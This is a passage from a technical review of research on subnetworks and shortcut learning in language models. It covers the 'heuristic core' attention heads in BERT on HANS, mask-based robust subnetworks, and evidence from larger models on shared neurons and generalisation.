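If competition explained BERT's behaviour on HANS, subnetworks that generalise differently should share few heads. The model's effective size (the size of the smallest subnetwork that comes within three points of its accuracy) should also fall when the model begins to generalise, as it did in the grokking experiments.

Bhaskar and colleagues found neither. Nine heads appeared in all the subnetworks, including those that didn't generalise at all. If 12 masks each kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads kept by all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008. The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks from earlier in training, before the model could handle misleading pairs. During training, the effective size stayed roughly constant for MNLI but rose steeply for HANS as the model learned to generalise.

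The masks should overlap somewhat more than chance, because each had to reproduce the same answers on ordinary examples. Some of the shared heads may be necessary for any solution. In Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 17 components shared by the circuits for six different tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker.

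The rise in effective size also depends on the search. The search required masks to preserve answers on ordinary examples, so it could have missed a small subnetwork that handled misleading pairs.

Removing heads from the full model gives stronger evidence. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the four kinds of misleading HANS pair on the right:

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Extra phrase ("by the manager") | "If" clause | Clause after "believed" |
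|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Core head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Core head 10 in layer 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three core heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Bhaskar and colleagues call nine of the model's attention heads the heuristic core. Removing three of them barely affects performance on MNLI but almost eliminates the model's ability to recognise a swapped subject and object. These three heads aren't enough to provide that ability, since they also appear in the subnetworks that lack it. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the core heads compute simple features, which other heads use to detect when the shortcut is wrong. Four of the nine core heads attend to words that occur in both sentences, which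 fits this explanation.

The core head in the fourth row of the table is an exception. Removing it makes the model better at both kinds of embedded clause, so the head seems to push the model towards the shortcut. There may therefore be some competition alongside the shared features, at least for these sentences.

A second experiment used a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of them also belonged to the MNLI core. These heads may have detected repeated words before fine-tuning. This test is weaker evidence about generalisation because the full model got only 14.8% of the misleading question pairs right.

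RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, gave similar results. Removing its 11 shared heads one at a time did less damage than in BERT, but more than removing other heads. GPT-2, which generates text, fitted the pattern less well. The full model scored above 30% on only one kind of misleading pair, and the subnetworks' average accuracy on that kind rose from 26.9% to 33.9% when the share of removed components increased from 40% to 60%. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 may also have learned shortcuts for detecting contradictions.

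### What this means for an unbiased module

In the linear example of Zhang and colleagues, deleting the spurious weights leaves a classifier that uses only the invariant feature. The heuristic core suggests that this won't always work. To notice that "doctor" and "president" have swapped places, a model has to find both words in both sentences. A head that finds repeated words can therefore support the shortcut and provide information needed to correct it. Removing that head would harm the correct rule as well as the biased one.

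A subnetwork can follow the shortcut without the heads that correct it, but those heads can't correct it without the core. This one-way dependence differs from the double dissociation that Lepori and colleagues found in some of their odd-one-out networks. A subnetwork that handles HANS correctly could still be a functional module, but it would probably have to include the parts that detect word overlap.

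*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) also found that a subnetwork from early in training was not enough later. It trained a language model on an artificial language of interleaved brackets, used that language to select half of the model's attention heads, and then trained the model on ordinary text. The selected heads alone did worse on ordinary text than the full network, so some of the other heads had become useful.

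Models can also build on general rules when they memorise exceptions. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small Transformer on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers deliberately wrong. For the problems with wrong answers, the model first learned to give the correct sum, which it had never seen, and only later switched to the wrong answer in its training data.

Even then, it computed the correct sum. In the third of four layers, a method that reads off a model's provisional answer found the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. In the last layer, these figures were close to 0% and 100%. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues removed information about who the mentor was, the model also got worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, although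 it could in principle have recalled them without that information. Here too, one mechanism depends on another, so they aren't separate modules.

### Robust subnetworks in BERT

An earlier paper, *A Win-win Deal* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2022), masked individual weights in BERT and found sparse subnetworks that avoid the shortcut, although the heuristic core might suggest that none exist. It tested them on natural language inference, detecting equivalent questions, and fact verification, each with a test set on which a known shortcut fails.

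When they trained masks on ordinary data with the ordinary loss, the subnetworks did slightly better than the full model on the misleading sentences and questions. Using a loss that discourages the shortcut increased the gain. This loss requires a second, very simple model that sees only hand-picked spurious features, such as the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. If $p_m(k)$ and $p_b(k)$ are the probabilities that the main model and the simple model give to label *k*, and *y* is the right label, the loss is

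$$-\ln\frac{p_m(y)\,p_b(y)}{\sum_k p_m(k)\,p_b(k)}.$$

Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, while the simple model gives 0.9 to "follows" and 0.05 to each of the others. The loss is 0.11 if "follows" is right and 3.00 if "contradicts" is right, compared with 1.10 in either case under ordinary training. Learning the shortcut therefore reduces the main model's loss only a little, while learning the exceptions reduces it a lot. Training these masks doesn't require out-of-distribution data, but the researcher has to know what the shortcut is.

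Liu and colleagues also tested BERT-large, a bigger version of the model. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| BERT-large model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, ordinary loss | 86.84 | 69.44 |
| Full model, loss against the shortcut | 86.25 | 76.27 |
| First model with a mask, 50% of weights removed | 85.47 | 75.40 |
| First model with a mask, 70% removed | 77.54 | 60.19 |
| First model with a mask, removal increased gradually from 50% to 70% | 84.83 | 70.18 |

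All three masks used the loss against the shortcut. The best one raised accuracy on HANS by about six points, but training the full model with the same loss raised it by almost seven. As in Park and colleagues' image classifiers, most of the benefit seems to come from the training signal. The mask is still useful because it gets nearly the same result with half the weights.

Liu and colleagues infer that the biased model already encoded a less biased solution, because mask training leaves the weights unchanged. Another of their experiments weakens this inference. They trained masks on BERT before any fine-tuning on the tasks, and the resulting subnetworks were competitive with a fully fine-tuned model with up to half the weights removed. These masks must have adapted BERT to new tasks, as the *Piggyback* masks did with an image classifier. Masks on the fine-tuned model gave better results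 overall, so fine-tuning does help.

To estimate the best possible result, the researchers added HANS training examples to the data used to learn the mask, much as Zhang and colleagues did for their oracle subnetwork. With 20–70% of the weights removed, subnetworks of the fine-tuned model reached nearly 100% accuracy on the HANS test examples and scored close to the full model on MNLI. The researchers also reset the kept weights to their values before fine-tuning and trained them on MNLI alone. With half the weights removed, this subnetwork reached nearly 90% on HANS.

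These results are much better than those of the subnetworks in *The Heuristic Core*, but the two papers don't contradict each other. Liu and colleagues selected from 84 million individual weights and trained their masks on thousands of examples where the shortcut fails, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues selected only whole components and trained their masks to reproduce the model's answers. A robust subnetwork might also keep the heuristic core and use it correctly. Neither paper tests this, but one could check which heads the robust subnetworks use and whether those subnetworks still work without the core.

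The near-perfect score is also specific to HANS. On the other two tasks, the gap in accuracy between ordinary and misleading examples narrowed considerably, but accuracy on the misleading examples fell short of 100%. For fact verification, the researchers had only 708 out-of-distribution examples to train the mask.

### Larger generative models

Bhaskar and colleagues caution that models with seven billion parameters or more may generalise differently. Nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on a generative model of that size. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and tested it on HANS, but did not look for subnetworks. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) extracted subnetworks from Llama-3-8B, but for different personalities. These subnetworks lost little accuracy on general benchmarks, which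 doesn't show how they handle data on which a shortcut fails.

There is some evidence that parts of large language models specialise. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared circuits for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Tasks used overlapping neurons in the models if they use the same brain network in humans, and distinct neurons if they use different brain networks. This specialisation is between broad kinds of task, and two solutions to the same task could still share most of their neurons.

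Other studies suggest that sound and faulty mechanisms can compete in larger models. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how six models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama2-7b, close nested brackets, and attributes their errors to faulty mechanisms that outweigh sound ones. Few components were reliable in general. The paper lists 22 attention heads in GPT-2 Large that worked on at least one of four subtasks. Of these, 18 worked on only one subtask and the other four worked on two.

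If faulty components merely interfere, removing them should help. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results after removing neurons associated with shortcuts from one layer in each of three models with about seven or eight billion parameters. In the heuristic core, by contrast, removing shortcut heads usually made results worse. However, the pruning method uses accuracy on a sample of examples to choose the layer and the number of neurons, so some of the improvement may come from adapting the model to the task.

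Memorised text doesn't seem to occupy one separable part either. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads from three models and reduced their verbatim reproduction of training text by 44–94%. The models didn't get worse at modelling language on the benchmark used to choose the heads. Removing different sets of heads, chosen by different methods, had similar effects. The paper has not yet compared memorised text with other equally predictable text.

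*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether shared parts explain generalisation in large models, though it doesn't use learned masks. The study tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same problems written in digits ("44 + 22") and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, the researchers identified the 1% of neurons in the MLP layers that contributed most to the model's answers.

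The neurons for digits and for English words had an average IoU of 0.145, so about a quarter of them were the same. The IoU was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random selections would have an IoU of about 0.005. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant with only 13 models.

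Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse, and here it goes along with better generalisation. The pattern also held for individual problems within most models, which makes it less likely that better models have more overlap and higher accuracy for some other reason. Answers in words were almost always wrong when the neurons for digits contributed little to them, and more likely to be right, though still often wrong, when those neurons contributed a lot.

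De Varda and colleagues also intervened on these neurons and found that the neurons' causal effect predicted whether the model would solve a problem. But they compared predictors in only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. There, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word predicted correct answers slightly better in English and much better in Spanish and Italian. The researchers have no theory of why shared neurons and generalisation are associated, and they point out that two formats could use the same neurons for different computations.
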